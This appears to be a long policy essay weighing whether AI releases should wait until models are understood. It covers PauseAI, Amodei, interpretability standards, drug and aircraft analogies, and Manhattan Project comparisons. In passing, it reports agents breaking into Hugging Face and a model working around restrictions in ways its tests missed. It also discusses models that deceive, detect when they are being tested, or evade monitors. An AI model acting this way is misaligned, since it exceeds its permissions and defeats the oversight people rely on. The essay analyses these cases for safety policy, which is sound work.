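The Center for AI and Digital Policy filed its complaint the day after the letter came out, though it had announced its plan ten days earlier (Fortune, 2023). American law treats a business practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. To show that GPT-4 met this description, the group quoted OpenAI's own documents, in which the company acknowledged that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes and that its safeguards were limited and "brittle". The group asked the commission to halt further commercial deployment and to require an independent assessment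 before any future release. It is not clear whether GPT-4 itself would have had to come off the market.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (2023) told the commission at a public meeting that its complaint had at first not even been acknowledged. It sent more evidence on 10 July. Three days later, the Washington Post reported that the commission had sent OpenAI a formal demand for information. *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, a note by the law firm Rothwell Figg, mentions both the timing and several lawsuits against OpenAI from the month before, so the complaint may not have prompted the demand.

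The commission asked OpenAI about privacy, data security and harm to consumers, including to their reputations, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). The questions were about what ChatGPT had done to people, and the investigation did not stop OpenAI from releasing new models. In November 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy was still urging the commission to issue an order. EPIC, a privacy group, filed another complaint about OpenAI in October 2024.

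PauseAI mainly wants to stop training, but it also wants releases to be controlled. PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty and an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, to approve deployments and large training runs. Independent testers would attack each model to look for dangerous capabilities, and developers could deploy it only if the testers found none. PauseAI (2025) replaced GPT-4 as the training limit with new criteria, including a score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. GPT-4 scored about that, so the limit had hardly moved. PauseAI (2026) would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto a superhuman system's deployment even if the system was safe, for instance because they objected to its values. More research into neural networks would not settle such an objection.

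No such treaty exists, and PauseAI conceded in 2025 that the international AI summits had produced nothing legally binding. The movement is still small. Its British branch costs about £100,000 a year to run, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, and hundreds of people joined its march to Downing Street in November 2026, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that American protesters had called for a freeze on rapid AI development a month earlier. Some politicians agree. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

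None of these campaigners would make a scientific explanation of the network a condition of release. PauseAI's rule would block a model that could break into computers even if researchers understood it perfectly, and it could allow a weak model that nobody understood. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came closer to such a condition in 2023. Marcus quotes him as saying that developers shouldn't scale up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". But that condition applies only to building larger systems and would leave existing ones on sale.

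### Amodei's race between understanding and capability

Amodei accepts much of the argument for waiting. In his 2025 essay he wrote that he was very concerned about deploying extremely capable systems without better understanding how they work, and that it was "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought companies might have AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years.

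Five to ten years from 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so on these dates the systems could arrive three to nine years before the scan. Anthropic set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Meeting it would narrow the gap, but Amodei's own forecast was more cautious.

He didn't conclude that companies should stop. He thought AI's progress was too powerful to halt but that people could still influence the order in which things happened. So he wanted more interpretability research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. If the export limits gave democratic countries a lead of one or two years, those countries could use part of it for interpretability research before building the most powerful systems. Without a lead, he expected competition with China to make any slowdown essentially impossible. But even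 a two-year delay would not cover the three-year gap at the short end of his estimates, unless the research went faster than he expected.

In a footnote, Amodei doubted that companies could slow down even within democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He compared trying to slow them down to trying to stop a freight train with a toe. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", but that no such evidence existed and interpretability was the most likely way to find it. Supporters of a pause want to give researchers time to understand the models, but on Amodei's account they may need that understanding first to persuade anyone to pause.

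Amodei's footnote is about what is politically and commercially possible, so it doesn't show that a pause would be a bad idea. He also heads a company that sells the models. The footnote covers slowdowns in general, not release pauses in particular. Under a release pause, a developer could keep training, so it would lose less of its technical lead than under a training pause. But it would lose sales of new models, and Amodei thought nobody could resist that commercial pressure. He wrote the footnote more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and has since argued for slowing down, though still not for stopping.

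### How much understanding would be enough

A rule against releasing AI systems until they are understood is useful only if someone can say when that condition has been met. A regulator could ask for a full explanation of the model, reliable detection of dangerous traits, or a safety case.

A full explanation would account for everything the model does, as one can for the network with three weights that computes a tax. Researchers are far from being able to do this for large models. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features, or combinations of neurons that match recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic has found 3 per cent or less of the model's features, and a list of concepts still doesn't explain how the model combines them. A regulator that insisted on a full explanation would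 block every new large model for the foreseeable future, including any safer than those already on sale.

Holding back releases until people understand the systems in full detail would also be stricter than necessary. Amodei gives snowflakes and economies as examples of things people understand in principle but not in detail. Establishing that a model won't help make a weapon doesn't require knowing how it writes a sonnet.

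Under a detection test, the developer would only have to show that a model lacks certain traits, such as a tendency to deceive its users. In a similar exercise at Anthropic, one team planted a fault in a model and other teams had to work out what was wrong with it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams knew there was something to find, and a planted fault may be easier to spot than one that arises in ordinary training.

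Suppose that 100 of 2,000 models are deceptive, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It passes 5 deceptive models and 1,805 honest ones, which lowers the share of deceptive models from one in 20 before the test to about one in 360 among those that pass, though half of the 190 models it flags are honest. Now suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of the models deliberately trained to deceive but only 60 per cent of those that became deceptive without such training. If all 100 deceptive models are of the second kind, it misses 40, and about one in 46 of the models that pass is deceptive. Tests on deliberately trained deceivers would give the same results in both cases, so the developer would not know which risk it was taking.

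Making release depend on the detector could also make the detector less reliable. Amodei warns developers against training models on the results of interpretability tools, because the tools are valuable only as an independent check. He recommends treating them like a hidden exam and not using them too often during one training run. But a company whose finished model fails the check has a strong financial reason to adjust the training and try again until the model passes. A regulator would have to keep some of its tests secret, limit the number of attempts, or both.

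A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company wants to sell a model that writes and runs software. It might argue that there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that the model would attempt a serious break-in, and that its monitoring would miss such an attempt 1 time in 20. Multiplying these gives at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of an undetected attempt, but only if the two failures are independent. A model that had hidden its intentions during testing might also be good at hiding from the monitor, and then the risk could be close to 1 in 100. A reviewer would closely examine the assumption of independence, and interpretability might help to test it.

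The safety case seems the most workable of these tests. It uses whatever understanding exists, including a detector's results, and lets other safeguards make up for some of what is missing. It can also be specific to one use, so a regulator could accept a model for translation but not for running a company's servers. Developers of open-weights models would find a safety case much harder to write. They couldn't rely on monitoring or restrictions on use, so they would have to show that the model can't do serious harm in anyone's hands. The main weakness is that the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed, so someone independent has to be able to reject it.

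If the evidence about a model's safety were incomplete, a release pause would keep the model off the market until someone had shown that it was safe. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework under which a US government centre would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

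### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

People used aspirin and airplanes, like steam engines, before anyone could explain how they worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. The Wright brothers flew long before anyone had a modern theory of aerodynamics. If it was acceptable to give patients a drug that nobody could explain, it is hard to see why a chatbot's release should have to wait for an explanation.

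Marcus and Rempel Garner also compare AI with medicines, but they draw the opposite lesson. A drug company tests a new drug on a small group and moves to larger ones only when regulators have seen enough evidence of safety. As a warning, they cite thalidomide, a sedative sold under loose oversight around 1960 that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

The drug's later history supports both sides to some extent. Frances Kelsey, an American regulator, kept thalidomide off the US market because she found the manufacturer's evidence of safety inadequate, though she did not know how the drug harmed embryos. In 1998 the United States approved it for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to protect pregnancies. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it causes this harm until 2010. So regulators were right to hold the drug back, and later found a safe way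 to allow it, before they could explain how it caused harm. For AI, this favours requiring evidence that a system is safe rather than an explanation of how it works.

But trials may tell us less about a model than about a drug. A model might detect that it is in a trial and behave differently, which a drug can't do. Developers also keep updating their models, whereas a drug remains the same chemical. Customers find new uses for models, and some people look for ways to make them misbehave.

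Aircraft engineers also know many of the ways an aircraft can fail. They can calculate the load at which a wing should break, then bend one until it does. By contrast, people found out about a problem with Waymo's driverless cars only when it happened. Carchidi describes how a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put the traffic lights out of action, and a number of the cars stopped in the street. The company halted its service for the day, and nobody had to understand the cars' neural networks to take them off the road.

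Carchidi also cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who argues that drones had 30 years of sustained military research and development before wider use, while generative AI had none. Her comparison leaves out decades of academic work on neural networks, but it concerns the stage between the laboratory and the market, when engineers try a product in increasingly realistic conditions and learn from its early failures. Companies largely skipped that stage with chatbots. But Carchidi also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who observe that language models are still mostly absent from safety-critical work. A pause on all new releases would therefore delay many uses in which mistakes do little harm. Carchidi's recommendations include $1.5 billion for research over five years, mostly into combining neural networks with more explicit kinds of reasoning, but not a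 pause.

In one respect a closed model is safer to try out than a drug or an aircraft, because the developer can withdraw every copy within hours, so it is well suited to a staged release. A developer needs about 300,000 uses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. A thousand people using the model ten times a day would reach that number in a month, and if someone noticed the failure, the developer could stop the release before millions of people had the model. Open weights can't be released in stages like this, because any of the first thousand people to download the model can pass it on to everyone else.

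## The case for continuing to release while research goes on

A staged release limits how many people encounter a fault and gives the developer its first evidence of what people do with the model. Supporters of continued release think this evidence is worth more than the extra safety of waiting. They also argue that people need real systems to practise defending themselves, that researchers learn little from older models, and that every year of delay leads to avoidable deaths. Some of these arguments are strong objections to pausing releases but weak objections to pausing training, or vice versa.

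### What use reveals

OpenAI calls its policy "iterative deployment". The company tests a new model, releases it to a small group with safeguards in place, watches how people use and abuse it, fixes what it finds, and then widens the group. It explained why in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), soon after the open letter on training. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a new tool. It had already seen some of this after it began letting outside developers build on its models in June 2020. About two years later, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

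OpenAI's later post *How we think about safety and alignment* ties the policy to a view of how AI will develop. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case developers would learn little about it from today's models, and the safest course would be to treat each model with more caution than its abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says this is why it at first held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each giving developers practice for the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

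Continuing to release models while research goes on works only if lessons carry over from one model to the next and people can recover from the mistakes they make while learning. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". It also says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release a technology the model had developed but not the model itself.

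According to Fortune (2025), Brundage objected that the post leaned towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Even if people learn about a model by using it, what a company should have to prove before they start using it is a separate question.

OpenAI gives a more recent example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had trained a model to work alone on hard problems for long periods. Earlier models stopped when they ran into a restriction, but the new model often looked for a way round it. OpenAI's tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. Then it restored limited access.

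The example is good evidence that use can reveal what tests miss. But OpenAI found the failures during limited internal use, which a release pause would allow to continue. General release adds scale and variety, because millions of people use the model for purposes that nobody at the company would think of, though selected outside customers could supply some of that variety. This argument against a release pause therefore depends on failures that only a very large public would run into, and if such a failure is serious, people would discover it by being harmed.

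OpenAI also argues that people need time to adjust to AI and adjust better by using it. This is a stronger objection to a release pause. If companies spent two years training new models without releasing any, the public might have to adjust to two years of progress in a week. A training pause would avoid that problem, and people would keep learning about the models already released.

### Regulating uses instead of models

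Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, cares more about who gets to use powerful models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. His argument goes as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never help someone do harm.
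2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service.
3. The company's employees, and anyone who steals the weights, will still have the full model.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those few people will have more power than the rest of society can check.

Howard would regulate what people do with models. Someone who used a model to cause harm would be liable for it, and the model's maker usually would not be. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and riskier connections would first need a safety audit. Governments would also secure the things a criminal would need. Howard says that if a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but much smaller than restricting the world's computers.

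These rules would fit most everyday uses well, since a model that suggests recipes doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that controls a chemical plant. They would work less well for rare disasters. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets connects a model to equipment, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50,000, which gives it far too little reason to be careful. Audits would help if the inspectors knew what to look for.

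Howard also claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That was easier to believe when training mostly meant predicting text. Developers now let models carry out tasks with software tools during training and testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before their release. A law regulating how models are used would have to cover the developer's own use.

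Howard thought there was time to learn from experience, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 per cent. OpenAI expects the transformation to start within a few years. If OpenAI is right, legislators may have to write some rules before they have the experience he wants them to learn from.

Howard's worry about power applies most directly to a release pause. Company staff could spend years using models that nobody else had, and could use them to build even better ones. A training pause would not widen the gap between insiders and outsiders, since both would keep the models they had. Howard would object to it instead because he thinks people could join their home computers together to train large models, so a government could enforce limits on training only by watching everyone's machines.

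### Practice in defence

Howard expects most people to use powerful models to create things and to protect themselves. He argues that if security experts and biologists everywhere had the best models, they would find and counter threats better than a few employees at one company could. OpenAI and Amodei make narrower claims. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and listed defence against cyberattacks among the benefits (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei wrote the same day that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

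A general release gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day, so how much it helps defenders depends on how fast they can act on what they learn. A software company that finds a flaw can send its customers a fix within days. A laboratory that designs a vaccine still has to test and manufacture it, while someone spreading a disease needs no trials.

Developers could give defenders a head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, includes a period in which only selected defenders have access to the AI model. The probability that they finish putting it to use within τ years is 1 − e^(−μτ), where μ measures how fast they work. If μ is 2 a year, for example, the probability is 63 per cent after six months, 86 per cent after a year and 95 per cent after 18 months. The first six months add 63 percentage points and the third six months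 only 9, but in the economic model the loss from delay is the same for each. So a short head start may be worthwhile even if a long one isn't.

A release pause that allowed restricted access would give selected defenders such a head start. They would probably be large companies and government agencies, though, so a small hospital would have to rely on the repairs they passed on. A training pause could help defenders even more, because attackers' tools would stop improving while defenders prepared, for as long as nobody outside the pause built better ones.

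### Whether research needs newer models

Pausing to do research makes sense only if researchers can learn what they need to know from the models available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks this would not have been true of a pause in 2023. He writes that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the time could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Slowing down to work on those risks felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

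The comparison is partly right, because OpenAI could not have studied how to restrain a persistent model by watching models that gave up. The company also wrote in 2023 that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, because they followed instructions better and were easier to steer. But biologists learned a great deal about how genes switch on and off by studying bacteria, and much of that knowledge helped them understand people. Research on small networks may likewise reveal mechanisms that large ones share, even if a small network has no deception to study.

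Amodei's remark also doesn't count against a pause today. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Even if researchers need newer models, companies don't have to release them to the public. A company can study a new model internally, as OpenAI did with its persistent model, and Hammond would have the government study even stronger models at secure sites. The bacteria argument is therefore an objection to pausing training. It counts against pausing releases only where that would shut out researchers outside the company, and a government could require companies to give them access.

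*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out the timing problem mathematically, comparing how much another month of research would reduce the danger ahead with the risk of spending that month at the current level of capability. In an example with invented figures, the chance of disaster ahead is 10 per cent, and a month's research would remove a fiftieth of it, or 0.2 percentage points. If each month of waiting carries a risk of 0.05 points, the delay is worth it. But if the models being studied are so unlike later ones that the research removes only a five-hundredth of the danger, the gain is 0.02 points, and the developer would do better to move on. Amodei judges that research was unproductive in 2023 and is productive now, but nobody has measured the real figures.

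Others think a year or two wouldn't be enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years. If so, the choice is harder for anyone who wants to wait, because the benefits lost grow with each year.

### What a delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, many people who could have lived would die during a long pause. People would also miss out on higher incomes.

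A simple condition weighs these losses against the danger. Let V be the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, c the benefit lost for each year of delay, and T the length of the delay in years. Holding back pays if

V × (fall in the probability of catastrophe) > c × T.

For example, if c is 1 per cent of V and T is two years, the delay loses 2 per cent of V. It is then worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than two percentage points, such as from 10 per cent to below 8.

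For most systems, a value of 1 per cent for c is probably too high. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the 8 billion alive. If V is the lives of everyone now alive, c would come close to 1 per cent only if the withheld system could have prevented nearly every death and also raised incomes. If it could have prevented one death in ten, c would be about 0.075 per cent, and a two-year delay would be worthwhile if the risk fell by more than 0.15 percentage points.

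The fall in risk is even harder to estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that each extra year of alignment research might lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 1 per cent, but this figure is a guess. If it means one percentage point, a two-year delay would lower the risk by two points. The benefit of the delay would then equal its harm if c is 1 per cent, and would be about 13 times the harm if c is 0.075 per cent. The paper also says that other future technologies could be as dangerous as AI. If they are more dangerous than AI, or the danger from them is growing, building superintelligence sooner might reduce the total risk.

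The yearly loss from a pause, c, would be lower for a release pause than for a training pause. During a release pause, people would keep the models they already had, and a developer could still use a new model to design drugs and then license the drugs. A training pause would also hold up the discoveries that later models might make. But a release pause would do less about accidents inside laboratories. If most of the danger comes from those accidents, a release pause might not be worthwhile even if c is small.

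A pause may also delay AI by much less than the length of the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that a laboratory that waits will have more computing power when it resumes. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

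### The assumptions behind Jones's and Bostrom's results

Economists and philosophers have calculated how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits, and their results differ widely. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. His result depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

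A simplified version shows why. Let x be a person's income as a multiple of today's, and suppose a year of life is worth 7 − 1/x. A year is worth 6 at today's income, and unlimited income would raise that to 7. The person would accept a risk p of immediate death in return for unlimited income if 7 × (1 − p) is more than 6, which allows a risk of up to about 14 per cent. Someone for whom extra income loses value faster, and who values a year at 6.5 − 1/(2x²), would accept only about 8 per cent.

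If AI also doubled the person's remaining years, success would be worth 14 instead of 7 for each year the person now has left. Without AI, each of those years is worth 6, so the gain would rise from 1 to 8. Extra years lose their value more slowly than extra income does.

| What successful AI provides | Highest acceptable risk, value of a year 7 − 1/x | Highest acceptable risk, value of a year 6.5 − 1/(2x²) |
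|---|---|---|
| Unlimited income | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited income and twice as many years | 57% | 54% |

Jones's own calculation follows the same pattern. According to Markus Academy's (2025) notes on one of his talks, the acceptable risk falls if people already value their lives more highly or are more averse to risk, or if the economy would have grown quickly without AI. It rises sharply if AI also reduces mortality.

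The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives even more weight to longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

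In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is 97 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that many people can expect now. Bostrom has said that this doesn't make such a risk acceptable, because the model leaves out considerations such as how the gains are shared and whether the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. His later models include more of these.

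If V also includes future generations, a much smaller reduction in risk justifies a delay, because people not yet born lose everything in an extinction but almost nothing if a cure arrives two years late. If V is 100 times the value of everyone now alive, and the yearly loss from delay is still 1 per cent of the value of present lives, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.02 percentage points.

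The surgery comparison has other limits. A patient consents to an operation, whereas a few companies would decide for everybody. A patient who would accept a 20 per cent risk of death might also prefer to wait two years for a surgeon who could reduce it to 10 per cent. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and counts Bostrom's paper as part of it.

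For many settings of his model, Bostrom finds that the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. That plan is closer to a release pause than to a training pause, although both critics and supporters tend to read his analysis as an argument for hurrying.

### Why Amodei opposes a stop but wants a slower pace

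Amodei thinks the risk of building AI depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He wrote in November 2026 that the risks can be "very small" with the right choices.

He gave three reasons against stopping or pausing development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants a slower pace because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because the break-in at Hugging Face persuaded him that a more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. By a slower pace he means giving companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to check the work, while training continues.

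*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the first reason seems to apply only if America, or Anthropic alone, stopped and China didn't. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, the case for continuing would rest only on the benefits of AI and the belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei holds that belief or how he would find out if it were wrong.

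Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. He and Amodei both worry about falling behind China, but they disagree about whether to seek an agreement before continuing development and how long the safety work will take.

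Amodei's rivals have moved somewhat closer to his position. OpenAI called smarter AI imperative and, on the same day, endorsed capability thresholds like those in Pachocki's proposal, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

Amodei's three reasons for not stopping development are weaker as objections to a release pause, because a company can keep training during the pause and so loses less of its lead over foreign rivals. A release pause does withhold some benefits, at least for a while. But believing that safe AI is possible doesn't justify selling a particular model before someone has checked it, and Amodei would let the government block a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

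## Is the Manhattan Project the right comparison?

The longer the research takes, the greater the downsides of pausing releases. Anyone who wants new models to wait for the research therefore has to believe that a government can speed it up a great deal. The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a government speeding up work by spending more money, though its goal was to build a bomb rather than to understand a technology like deep learning.

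### What the money paid for

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and within weeks physicists had explained the result and worked out how much energy it released. The American effort stayed small until June 1942, when President Franklin Roosevelt told the Army to take charge of building atomic weapons. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District that August, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, and tested the first bomb just under three years later, on 16 July 1945.

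The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to Stine's (2009) report for the US Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That is a little over $30 billion in today's money. In its most expensive year, the project took 0.4 per cent of American national income, equivalent to about $120 billion today. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 was $148 million, but the project had spent almost nine times as much, $1.3 billion, by the end of 1944.

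Very little of the Manhattan Project's money went to science. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945. About 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where factories separated out the explosive form of uranium, and 21 per cent to Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, got 4 per cent. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) reports from a once-secret personnel history that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand at most. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war. Many were builders who didn't stay long. At Hanford, about a fifth of them left every month.

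The project spent some of its money on alternatives in case one approach failed. In 1942 nobody knew which bomb fuel would be easier to make, so the project made both uranium and plutonium. It also used three methods of enriching uranium, which the K-25 Atomic History Center's *The Manhattan Project* lists as electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and liquid thermal diffusion. Engineers eventually ran the three in sequence, with each plant further enriching the previous one's output. Los Alamos also developed two types of bomb. The simpler design fired one piece of uranium into another, but this wouldn't work with plutonium, so the laboratory had to find a way to crush a ball of plutonium with explosives.

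### Speed, money, talent and state direction

Hammond wants to copy most of this, including the speed, the secure sites and the government's power to make companies take part. Other admirers are more selective. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons are about talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them while the United States forgets them.

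The talent would be hard to gather again. Many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war then let the government put nearly everyone with the right skills to work on one problem. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, doubt that any modern state outside wartime could do the same with AI researchers, who work for competing companies. (Joseph D. Martin and Marta Halina wrote the essay in 2019, in reply to calls for a crash programme to build AI.)

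State direction also went further than most supporters of a public project would want. The government took the land for its three main sites by compulsory purchase, and some residents had only 30 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. In 1944 congressional leaders gave the project what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about it. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the government ran the work from the start and understood the science, an advantage it lacks with AI. A public project on neural networks would have to begin by getting access to other people's models.

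Money would be the easiest feature of the Manhattan Project to copy, but it would no longer set a government apart from private companies. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas calculated that 0.4 per cent of American national income was about $80 billion a year, and thought that an AI project on the Manhattan scale would be effectively beyond the means of private companies. Five years later, Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on infrastructure.

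### The physics came first

The bomb's builders also started with most of the science done. By 1942 they had about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics behind them, and they knew that enough of the right material, packed closely enough, would explode. They still had to separate the uranium, manufacture the plutonium and work out how to pack the material together, which was difficult but mostly engineering. Martin and Halina argue that AI has no such foundation, because nobody understands the principles of intelligence in either animals or machines. Researchers don't even agree on how to recognise general intelligence, whereas everyone who saw the first atomic test knew that it had worked.

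This is now a weak objection to building powerful AI. Companies have since made far more capable systems without any theory of intelligence, largely by training bigger networks on more data.

A project to understand neural networks can't get round the problem in the same way, because it would be paying for the very science that is missing. It has less in common with the Manhattan Project than with the physics of the 1930s, which fairly small university groups did for a tiny fraction of the money. Levin and Maas suggest that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

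Money might help research on neural networks more than it would have helped research on the atom in 1932. Researchers can copy a network, change one part and run it again, and with more chips they can do this more often. But uranium had the same properties in 1945 as in 1932, while companies replace their models every few months. Even if researchers worked faster, the models they explained could already be out of date.

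### Six signs that a field is ready

Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell when a crash programme to build AGI would succeed. Their central idea is a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of great insights, which hiring thousands of people won't speed up much. They propose six signs that the surface area has become large enough. The same signs can also be applied to understanding neural networks.

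A field that is ready for a Manhattan Project has a list of smaller problems whose solutions would together solve the main one. The bomb's builders had such a list by 1942. Researchers who study the insides of networks also have plenty of well-defined problems, such as finding which information a network uses to produce an answer. But nobody has shown that solving all of them would allow a developer to promise that a model will behave well. By proposing to start with a small team that works out what needs doing, Byrd concedes that the list doesn't exist yet.

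Levin and Maas also look for a "production function", a reliable estimate of how much progress a given amount of money or equipment will produce. Suppose a bomb needs 60 kilograms of enriched uranium and one enrichment unit makes a kilogram a month. Ten units will take six months and twenty will take three, so planners can calculate how many they need to meet a deadline. Nobody can do the same calculation for understanding deep learning, because nobody knows what to count or how much of it is enough. OpenAI's experiment on GPT-2 counted well-explained neurons, but neurons may be the wrong thing to count.

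A large public project is more likely to work if progress depends more on equipment than on ideas, since a government can buy more chips more easily than it can produce more discoveries. Understanding neural networks takes both. Academics lack the computing power needed to study large models, and experienced researchers are scarce. If AI systems could do more of the research, extra funding would lead to progress more directly, though people would still need a way to check the results.

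Working in parallel has better prospects. One team can study deception while another studies arithmetic, and a third can try a completely different method on the same model. Suppose three independent methods each have a 40 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, and with ten methods it is over 99 per cent. This is why the Manhattan Project paid for several ways of making fuel. But suppose that all the methods for understanding networks work only if a network's behaviour can be divided into parts small enough for a person to follow, and that there is only an even chance that it can. Then the chance of success can't exceed 50 per cent, however many teams the government pays for.

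Quick feedback also makes money more useful, because researchers can drop bad ideas early. Feedback on small questions is almost immediate, as when researchers at Transluce checked whether their change had fixed the model's mistake about 9.11 and 9.9. The most important questions take much longer. To test whether a detector catches models that became deceptive without anyone training them to, researchers need such a model and another way of knowing that it is deceptive.

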